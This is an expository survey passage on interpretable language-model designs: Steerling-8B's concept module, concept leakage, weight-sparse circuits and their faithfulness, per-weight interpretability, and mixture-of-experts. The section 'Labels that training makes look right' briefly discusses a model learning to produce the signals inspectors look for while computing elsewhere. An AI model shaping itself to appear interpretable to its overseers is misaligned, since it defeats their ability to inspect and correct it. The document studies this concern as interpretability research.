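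Even if adversarial training stops a linear classifier from finding concept information in the unsupervised layer, a more complex classifier might still find it. And with two to 14 concepts, the named part of the model can describe a text's topic or sentiment but little else, so the unlabelled neurons still have to supply most of the information needed to choose each word.

### A library of 33,732 labels

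Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has thousands of times more named concepts. Nobody could label its training text by hand, so Madsen and colleagues built an automatic system called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model attach 10 to 15 tags to each, which produced about 14 million different tags. They then grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.

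The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 are topics, such as "gradient clipping for recurrent networks", roughly 80 are for tone, 38 are for references to demographic groups and 8 are for matters related to alignment. A smaller model then applied the labels to 11 billion passages. Steerling learned its concepts from these labels, which were rather loose. On passages the smaller model had not seen in training, a language model acting as judge gave the smaller model's labels an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means moderately present.

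A fluent name might also hide a meaningless cluster. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues gave nine people lists of words typical of 100 concepts. They ranked a word $w$ for concept $c$ by its lift,

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

which is how much more common the word is in passages with the concept than in all passages. The participants had to name the concept and rate whether the words formed a recognisable one. In 55% of the 303 responses they said that the words did, 27% were borderline, and in 17% they found the words incoherent.

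Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The machine's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average and the human ones 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the raters were not simply approving any plausible name. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because it had seen up to 100 tags for each cluster, while the people who wrote names had only the word list. The study tested the library rather than Steerling, so it can't show that the model uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

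### How Steerling-8B splits a hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Instead of writing strictly from left to right, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the blank where it has the most confidence. Otherwise, most of it is an ordinary transformer. The difference that matters here is a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output layer, which divides the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

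$$\bar h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\hat k} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\hat u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

The known part $\hat k$ is the sum of the Atlas concepts' directions $K_i$, each multiplied by an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The unknown part $\hat u$ is computed the same way from 101,196 unlabeled concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In the later stages of training, the module uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token.

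Training combines four losses. The language-modelling loss rewards the model for filling blanks correctly. The concept loss compares its known concepts with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole passage and not to a particular word, so the model first combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the different tokens $t$:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

If the activation is 0.5 at one token, 0.2 at another and zero elsewhere, the combined value is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. One strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough to make the combined value high.

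The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the correct known concepts. This should leave little for the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts to discourage them from encoding the same information. Training also randomly drops the residual so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

The language-modelling loss can also corrupt the named concepts. If extra information in the activation for "sports" would help to predict the next word, training will tend to put it there. Madsen and colleagues tried to limit this with teacher forcing, which replaces the model's own concept activations with the Atlas labels before they reach the output layer. They used teacher forcing at every step at the start of pretraining and later half the time. In a second stage, on another 150 billion tokens, they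 reduced it to zero, because the finished model has to work without labels.

### Setting a concept to zero

Suppose a sentence begins "For the pain, the surgeon prescribed" and the next word might be "morphine". A concept for pain relief has an activation of 0.9, and the dot product of its direction and the output weights for "morphine" is 2.0, so it contributes $0.9 \times 2.0 = 1.8$ to the word's logit. A concept for hospital care contributes $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The unknown concepts add 1.5 in total and the residual adds 0.4, so the logit is 4.0.

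Someone who reads this breakdown would predict that setting the pain-relief concept to zero lowers the logit by 1.8. Whether it does depends on how they treat the residual:

| Contribution to the logit of "morphine" | Before | Concept set to zero, residual held fixed | Concept set to zero, residual recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital care | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
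| Residual | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

The prediction is exactly right if the residual is held fixed. But the formula defines the residual as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, so if the program recomputes it after the edit, the residual grows by as much as the concept shrank, and the logit stays at 4.0.

Madsen and colleagues are right that the breakdown is exact, but any vector can be written as the sum of any set of parts plus a residual, so the sum would still be exact if all the concept directions were random. When nobody edits anything, $\bar h$ equals $h$, and the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would without a concept module. Steerling is therefore not a bottleneck in Koh's sense. The module makes the model more readable only to the extent that training has moved the prediction out of the residual and into concepts with accurate names.

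Predicting one logit exactly also falls far short of controlling what the model writes. Removing a concept also removes its negative contributions, which makes some unrelated words more likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic publishing, the words "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their suppression method avoids this by lowering the scores of only the words that a concept favours.

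To strengthen a concept, they add its direction to the hidden state in several of the transformer's layers. This edit passes through non-linear layers, so the exact breakdown can't predict its effect. They tried it on 72 random concepts after pretraining, with a judge model scoring each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
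|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding the direction, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

For roughly a third of the concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added the concept's direction. The logits had an exact breakdown throughout, so an exact breakdown alone doesn't make a model controllable. Madsen and colleagues concluded that training had never included such edits, and they added short training phases in which the model had to respond to them. This helped, but the combined score was still no better than that from describing the concept in the prompt.

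### How much of the prediction do the concepts carry?

Madsen and colleagues measure the module's share of a prediction as

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

where $W_y$ contains the output weights for token $y$. On text held out from training, the average share was 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after the second stage and 0.893 after fine-tuning on instructions. So the residual accounts for 11 to 15% by this measure, and the model has not simply ignored its concept module.

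However, the measure counts named and unknown concepts together. In the "morphine" example the share is $3.6/4.0$, or 90%, but the named concepts supply only 2.1 of the 4.0, or about 53%. If they had supplied 0.1 and the unknown concepts 3.5, the share would still be 90%. The figure of 0.893 is therefore an upper limit on the named concepts' average share, which could be much lower.

Using absolute values also hides contributions that cancel out. Suppose the known concepts contribute 3.0 to a logit, the unknown ones −3.0 and the residual 0.7. The concepts add up to zero, so the logit of 0.7 comes entirely from the residual, but the module's share is again 90%.

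How much the unknown concepts matter for interpretability depends on whether people can name them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them by looking at the words each one favours most. Some are easy to identify, including concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. Guide Labs also computed a coherence score from the model's representations. Most unknown concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30 and most known ones around 0.35 to 0.45, with considerable overlap. The unknown concepts are named after training, like the features of a sparse autoencoder, and their names need the same checks. Unlike those features, they are part of the model and not of a separate network.

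The evidence on how much the residual matters is also mixed. Guide Labs' model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues compared small models trained with and without a residual, the gap in ability was large enough that they kept the residual. Those benchmarks may not test what the residual is needed for, or it may mainly help the rest of the model learn.

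### Concept leakage

Attributing a large share of a prediction to the named concepts would still be misleading if their activations carried more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this leakage with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two activations. The data contained no fours or fives, so the true concept values were useless and the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

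The information leaked because the activations were numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Each number reflects how far an image lies from the network's dividing line for the concept, and that distance also carries some information about the image in general. The researchers had trained the concept network first, without reference to odd and even digits, so the leak didn't depend on training the two networks together. It can happen whenever a later layer can use the extra information.

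A side channel doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had labelled neurons for only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two neurons had also encoded the missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled neuron for the third concept, but it didn't reliably encode that concept and sometimes encoded the two named ones instead.

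Removing correlations between concepts failed as well, since two variables can be uncorrelated and still share a lot of information. This matters for Steerling because its independence loss penalises only linear dependence. Madsen and colleagues reply that the output layer is linear, so linear independence separates the known and unknown contributions to a logit. That addresses double counting but doesn't rule out hidden information in the activation of a single named concept, which none of their four interpretability metrics tests for directly. By their own measure, the known and unknown parts became more dependent during instruction tuning, as the independence loss rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

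Steerling has some protection against leakage. In the digit experiment, a whole neural network could use the leaked information, whereas in Steerling a concept can only push the logits along one fixed direction. The limit of 32 known concepts per token also helps. Without it, the model could combine 33,732 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a mixture of concepts could approximate many hidden states regardless of the concepts' names. Another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests could measure the remaining leakage by checking whether one concept's activation predicts unrelated concepts.

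A stricter design can reduce leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each concept, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no concepts can leak information when there are enough of them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) adds that, for models with side channels, making the prediction depend on the bottleneck alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Choosing a design therefore partly means deciding how much leakage to accept, and some is probably unavoidable in a free-text model with an incomplete list of concepts.

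### The layers below the concepts

In both CB-LLM and Steerling, the concept layer comes after the whole transformer. At Steerling's size, the concept module has about 4% of the parameters. Breaking down the logit for "morphine" can show that the pain-relief concept raised it, but not how the earlier layers produced that concept's activation of 0.9. If those layers contain a mechanism for harmful answers, it is about as hard to find there as in any other transformer.

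Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. Steerling can also score how much each word of the prompt influences the output, using the blanks from its training as the baseline. These scores link the prompt to the output but still don't show the steps between them.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) criticises the usual reliance on a single concept stage near the output and instead makes concept dimensions readable at several layers of a transformer. But the model learns those dimensions without a list of labels, so people have to work out what they mean. The method is also for understanding text, not generating it.

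### Labels that training makes look right

A forum post about the announcement, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The worry comes from a broader argument that people shouldn't train a model on the signals they use to inspect it, because it may learn to produce the signals they look for while doing its real computation elsewhere.

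The objection is too strong as a claim about causes, because the known concepts lie on the path to the output, and changing one while holding the residual fixed changes the logits. But a weaker version holds, because accurate detection is poor evidence that the model uses the concepts in the way their names suggest. Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, but training directly rewarded agreement with the Atlas labels. CB-LLM's neurons were similarly accurate even when they had little influence.

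Better evidence comes from a test in which Madsen and colleagues had a judge model rate how well each concept's name matched the words its direction promotes most. The average was 3.73 out of 5 after pretraining, although no loss up to that point had linked a concept's name to particular words. Later scores of 3.77 and 3.81 are less informative, because the steering phases had by then explicitly trained the model to produce words typical of each concept. The judge was also the same language model that had written the names, so the test would be worth repeating with people.

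## Does removing most connections make a model readable?

CB-LLM and Steerling put a readable layer on top of a transformer that is otherwise as hard to read as any other. Weight-sparse training changes the transformer itself and needs no concept labels. The idea is that a neuron with a few connections should be easier to understand than one with thousands. Gao and colleagues, the OpenAI team that found the quotation-mark circuit, trained models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

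### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of these models share GPT-2's general design, with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, or channels. They learned to continue Python code written by other language models. In an ordinary model of this shape, every MLP neuron reads from all 2,048 channels. In the sparse models, each neuron has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

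Training starts with an ordinary dense model, meaning one whose weights are nearly all nonzero. After each optimiser step, the program keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix by absolute size and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the rule keeps half of a matrix containing 0.80, −0.05, 0.30 and −0.62, the matrix becomes 0.80, 0, 0 and −0.62. Every matrix keeps the same share of its weights, and that share shrinks gradually over the first half of training. The next step still updates the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if the update makes it large enough. The rule also leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop working.

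Removing most connections should discourage superposition. If a concept is spread over many channels, every neuron that uses the concept has to connect to all of them. A model with few connections can't do this for many concepts, so it works better when each concept has one channel.

In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao contrasts weight sparsity with the activation sparsity of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's features are rarely active, but each may still interact with most of the others. Setting most weights to zero guarantees few interactions. People also call mixture-of-experts models sparse because a router selects which weights to use for each token, but almost all of their weights are nonzero.

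A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

### Cutting the model down to one task

A model with few connections still has too many to read one by one. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable was assigned a set or a string earlier in the code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task.

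The search gives every node $i$ (a neuron, or a channel that a layer reads or writes) a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it goes. A removed node keeps its average activation $\bar x_i$ over the training text, whatever the prompt:

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i, \qquad \text{minimise } \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term of the objective is the pruned model's loss on the task, and the second is a penalty for each node it keeps. The model's weights don't change during the search. Ordinary gradient methods don't apply directly because each switch is either on or off. The researchers therefore attach a continuous number to each switch, turn the switch on when the number is positive, and treat the jump from off to on as a smooth slope when computing gradients. Afterwards they adjust the number of nodes until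 the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average than those of a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well, and this held across the range of target losses. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but a weaker model, while making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and a stronger model.

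Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the researchers measure circuit size, which is mainly by counting edges, the nonzero weights between nodes. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges, even if few of them matter. The same 20 nodes in a sparse model might have 15. A circuit with fewer edges is easier to read, but the lower count could reflect a simpler method of solving the task or just a lower density of connections.

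A circuit found this way is sufficient for its task by construction, because it reaches the target loss with everything else frozen at its average. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary. They froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, and performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the model doesn't contain a full backup. They needed to check this because other researchers have found redundancy in ordinary models.

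### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each step has a plain description. The tokenizer treats an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark as one token, with one version for single quotes and another for double quotes. The embeddings of these two tokens write to different channels of the residual stream.

The neuron that detects an opening mark and the one that records its type are both in the first MLP layer. The next step is in layer 10, where the attention head compares the current position with the earlier ones, finds the mark and copies its type.

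Suppose the comparison gives a score of 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The softmax gives the mark $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or 95%, of the attention. If the type neuron has the value +1 for a double mark, the head adds about +0.95 to the stream at the current position, which raises the logit of the double closing mark. With a single mark it adds about −0.95, which makes the single closing mark more likely. The length of the string hardly matters as long as the score at the opening mark is high enough.

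Gao and colleagues checked one simplification in this account, that the head's query is the same at every position. Replacing the query with a constant raised the average loss on all the training text by 0.000026, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147. The constant is a good approximation, though it loses a little information outside this task.

The circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The task uses 9 of them, and the other 32 presumably matter for other text. But one of the circuit's nodes seems to have the same meaning everywhere. Over the whole training set, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. The researchers picked this node as a good example and report that others are less tidy.

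### Counting brackets, and a mistake the circuit predicts

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is a list inside a list. The circuit for this task has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

Opening brackets write to three channels, and an attention head adds these up into a single signal that is active at every opening bracket. The head attends almost evenly to all the tokens so far, so it in effect computes the signal's average over them, which represents nesting depth. If the average is high enough, a head in a later layer raises the logit of the double closing bracket.

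An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on how much other text there is. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
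| Flat list after a comment with three stray opening brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes from the circuit and then found both in the unpruned model. Given a long nested list, the model closed only one bracket, and this error varied with the size of the depth signal. When a code comment contained unmatched brackets, the model closed a flat list with two brackets.

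This is better evidence than the ablation tests. The search for the circuit used neither kind of text, so a circuit that only happened to fit the task would be unlikely to predict the whole model's errors. Dense models of similar ability fail in the same way, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse training. Dense models may also count brackets by averaging, but a long list could be difficult for several reasons, so the shared errors are weaker evidence of this than finding the same mechanism would be.

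Gao and colleagues also simplified the circuit by hand to reach 7 nodes and 4 edges. After checking that some parts carried nearly the same signal as others, they removed the redundant ones and rescaled two activations to compensate. The circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task to guide them.

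The team worked through a third circuit, which tracks whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. An attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value. When the name appears again later, another head uses the copied name to find that place and copies the type from it. This explanation is partial. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team chose these tasks because their circuits looked simple.

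All 20 tasks concern Python syntax. In a comment on Gao and colleagues' forum announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which must involve more than two neurons and two attention channels. Explaining how a model writes a harmful answer would raise the same difficulty. Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be very large and complicated, and they suggest that people may need other AI systems to read them.

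### Bridges to existing models

Since nobody is likely to deploy a weight-sparse model, Gao and colleagues also tried to use one as a readable counterpart to an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates back.

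The training aims to make translation accurate and the two models interchangeable partway through a run. For the second goal, the program runs text through the dense model up to a given layer, translates the hidden state, and finishes with the sparse model. The final prediction should match the dense model's own. The program also switches in the opposite direction, from sparse to dense. A model with four attention layers and four MLP layers allows 256 mixtures of sparse and dense parts, so the training covers only those with a single switch.

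After training, a researcher can edit one readable channel in the sparse model, translate the edit through the bridge and add it to the dense model's activations. In one experiment, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the edit changed the sparse model's channel for quotation type to its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second experiment used a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "if" or "while", which should end in a colon. The edit made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

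Both edits were chosen by hand and made in one small dense model. They show that the dense model uses a direction for quotation type and that the bridge can find it, but not that the dense model computes the quotation type by the same steps as the sparse model. The researchers suggest training a bridged model on a narrow set of safety-relevant texts, such as cases of deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a frontier model can do.

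It is hard to establish whether sparse and dense models solve tasks in the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from a dense version and from one with 75% of its weights at zero. They measured overlap as the number of items found in both circuits divided by the number found in either.

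The lists of the ten most important attention heads had an overlap of 0.67, but many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken ties by the order in which it listed the heads. With random tie-breaking, the overlap was 0.03. The overlap for groups of connections was 0.16, about what chance would give.

The low overlap between heads is not very surprising, because two separately trained models need not use the same numbered head for the same job. Comparing connection groups is more informative, since it depends on layers and types of component instead of exact identities. Even so, Sheng and Fu describe two circuits that follow a similar path from reading the prompt to making the right answer more likely, with different components at each step. Researchers might therefore learn from sparse models what kind of mechanism to look for in a dense model, but not where to find it.

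Other researchers skip the sparse model and look for sparsity in the dense one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB, \qquad hW \approx \sum_i (h A_{:,i})\, B_{i,:}$$

Each term of the sum is a unit that reads a few numbers from the input $h$ and writes to a few numbers of the output. A researcher can switch off one unit without changing the others. This method imitated the original matrix as well as methods that train a separate network, using less than 1% of the data, and its circuits usually had fewer connections. It worked on single matrices in a model with 27 billion parameters, far larger than weight-sparse training can handle. Replacing every attention and MLP matrix at once also worked after some further training, but Yan and colleagues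 tried this only on the smallest version of GPT-2.

Deleting weights from a trained model may do less to make it readable. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained image model made its weights more modular but not its computation. However, dense language models may be easier to analyze than most people assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features.

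### Circuits that the model doesn't use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the main experiment on three English tasks, using small two-layer models trained on children's stories. The first task was to choose "he" or "she" after an opening such as "when leo ran to the beach". The second was to end a sentence about two people with the pronoun that matches the first person named, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

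The result mostly held. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the sparse models' advantage doesn't come entirely from counting connections. The circuits also looked sensible when Drori read through them, but comparing them with the models they came from revealed problems.

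To test whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No English text would teach a model this rule. Pruning still produced a very small circuit, of about 30 nodes, that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

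Circuits for the real tasks also had problems. In the complete model, one attention head attended from the last word to the person's name. In the pruned version, the same head attended evenly to the whole sentence, and the circuit worked only because pruning had kept channels that respond to names and hardly anything else. Someone reading the pruned circuit would miss how the complete model finds the name.

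Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One responded to questions in the pruned model, which used it to choose the punctuation, but in the complete model its value at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. In another circuit, a node was positive for male names before pruning and negative for female names afterward.

The task with two people gave the clearest contrast. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so two rules fit them equally well: match the first person's gender, or choose the opposite of the second person's. The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender, as in "when rita was at the house, mia hugged". The complete model chose the right pronoun in 81% of such cases, so it can't have been relying on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and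 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits relied on the second name and failed on almost all same-gender sentences.

Different random starts also produced circuits that behaved in opposite ways on new sentences. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term circuit non-uniqueness for cases where distinct circuits preserve a model's performance on a task equally well. Here, some circuits are worse descriptions of the model than others because they don't match what it does on new sentences.

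### How pruning can invent a circuit

A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems with another method, suggested that the problems arise because many nodes in a large network push an answer in opposite directions and cancel out. Pruning can then keep some of these nodes and remove others until the rest give the desired result.

Suppose four nodes contribute +4, −3, +2 and −3 to the choice of "is" over "when" after a male name. The total is zero, so the complete model favors neither word. If pruning removes the two negative nodes, the remaining two contribute +6, and the circuit strongly favors "is". That preference comes from the deletions, even though both remaining nodes are part of the original model.

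Drori found another way that pruning can produce misleadingly small circuits. Transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer and before the output. A pruned model adds less to the hidden state, so the rescaling multiplies what is left by a larger factor. A node that contributed a tenth of the hidden state might contribute half of it after pruning. When Drori kept the complete model's scaling factors, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model and worse in another, so this change alone doesn't solve the problem.

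The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off. In the example above, the adversary would switch the two negative nodes back on, the total would return to zero, and the circuit would fail the test. A circuit passes only if it gives the right answer whichever discarded nodes are on or off. The adversary needs some restrictions, because otherwise it could break even a good circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's team therefore makes the adversary use one choice for a whole batch of texts. A related method, adversarial parameter decomposition, uses such tests to split a model's weights into components, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies it to a small language model.

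Causal scrubbing is an older and stricter test. It replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on another, randomly chosen text. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent, such as those for two different double-quoted strings. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass this test, and that freezing nodes at their average is a weaker check. Drori suspects that causal scrubbing may be too strict, and recommends next choosing a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

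Drori's findings may not fully apply to the original circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that averages might have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The original study used averages and tested whether its circuits were necessary. It also used the bracket circuit to correctly predict new errors in the complete model, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed. The 16-fold figure is less well supported, because it comes from automatic pruning over all 20 tasks, and nobody read most of those circuits closely.

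Drori blames the pruning method and takes no position on whether sparse training is worthwhile. This seems right, because all four failures appear when a circuit is compared with the model it came from, and the model may still be readable by other means. For research on harmful content, the problem with pruning is more pressing than the question of whether sparse training is worthwhile. A method that can extract a rule for writing "is" after male names might also extract a tidy circuit for obeying harmful requests from a model that has no such mechanism.

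### Reading one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) avoids most of these problems by removing a single weight and leaving the rest of the model in place. It also uses ordinary training text instead of one task, so a weight doesn't count as interpretable if its role is clear in a few chosen examples but different elsewhere.

For each weight, the program sets it to zero and records where in the text the model's predictions change most. A language model looks at those places and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python test such as "the current token is a digit". To score a description $f$, the program keeps the weight at zero except where $f$ is true:

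$$r = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ is true. If the description covers every place where the weight matters, $r$ is 1. The program then restores the weight only where $f$ is false to get a second value, $v$, which should be near 0. The score is the smaller of $r$ and $1-v$. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the description applies to no more than half of the text. A description that picked out half of the text at random would score about 0.5.

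After one weight is removed from the OpenAI model, restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" recovers almost all of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovers almost none.

In two sparse models, one from OpenAI and one from Drori, 12 to 31% of the weights had a single short description that held up on new text. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, against 5 to 9% for two dense models. The gap grew under a stricter test, which required a weight to score clearly above an uninterpretable one across ten samples of text. A sizeable share of the sparse models' weights still passed, but almost none of the dense models' did. In Pythia-70m, the dense model that did worst, about half of the variation in scores came from which sample the program drew.

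The descriptions sometimes show that a first impression of a neuron was wrong. One neuron in the OpenAI model looks like a digit detector, but its nine input weights respond to different things, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In Drori's model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered", has separate weights that lower its activation for "thought" and "believed". The neuron distinguishes speaking from thinking, which a list of the words that activate it most wouldn't reveal.

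Explaining a weight can also require context. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The same mark can open or close a string, so no description based on the current token alone could explain this weight, and the best attempt scored −0.98. The score rose to 0.83 when the description could also refer to the eight previous tokens.

The method shows when a weight matters but not what it does. It also removes weights one at a time, so it will underestimate the importance of any weight whose role another can fill. The percentages vary by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but sparse models scored higher than dense ones with all four of the description-writing models tested.

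Most of the weights in the sparse models still have no working description. Some have too little effect to measure, and others may have a role that a short Python test can't express. Most successful descriptions refer to one token or a token and its neighbour. A weight that matters only when a user asks for help with a crime would need a description of what the request means, so it would count as uninterpretable under this method.

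## Can a model be divided into parts with one job each?

A single weight is usually too small a unit to explain the behaviour people care about. Some designs divide the computation into larger units, such as a small sub-network or one sense of a word, and use only a few of them for each token. Training determines what each unit does, and researchers work out its role afterwards from the text that activates it.

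### Ordinary experts

The most widely used design of this kind is the mixture of experts. It replaces each MLP layer with $N$ smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router. The router scores every expert for the current hidden state $x$, keeps the few with the highest scores, and converts those scores into weights $g_i$. All other experts get a weight of zero, so the model doesn't have to run them. The layer's output is

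$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i E_i(x)$$

Developers adopted this design to save computation, and it doesn't automatically produce experts whose jobs people can name. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly across experts, regardless of what the tokens mean. With only eight experts in a layer, each has to cover many unrelated subjects. Each expert is also a small dense MLP, so its neurons can still be polysemantic.

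### Making the experts sparser

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, try to fix the router and the neurons. They note that a mixture of experts is equivalent to one wide MLP containing every expert's neurons, each multiplied by the router's weight for that expert. Eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons. If the router uses two experts, at least 12,288 of those neurons are zero. A layer this wide, with so few neurons in use, should need less superposition.

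The MoE-X model makes two changes so that more neurons output zero. The first replaces the neurons' usual activation function, which almost never gives exactly zero, with ReLU, which gives zero for any negative input. In one model, this cut the average number of neurons with nonzero outputs from about 4,091 to 166.

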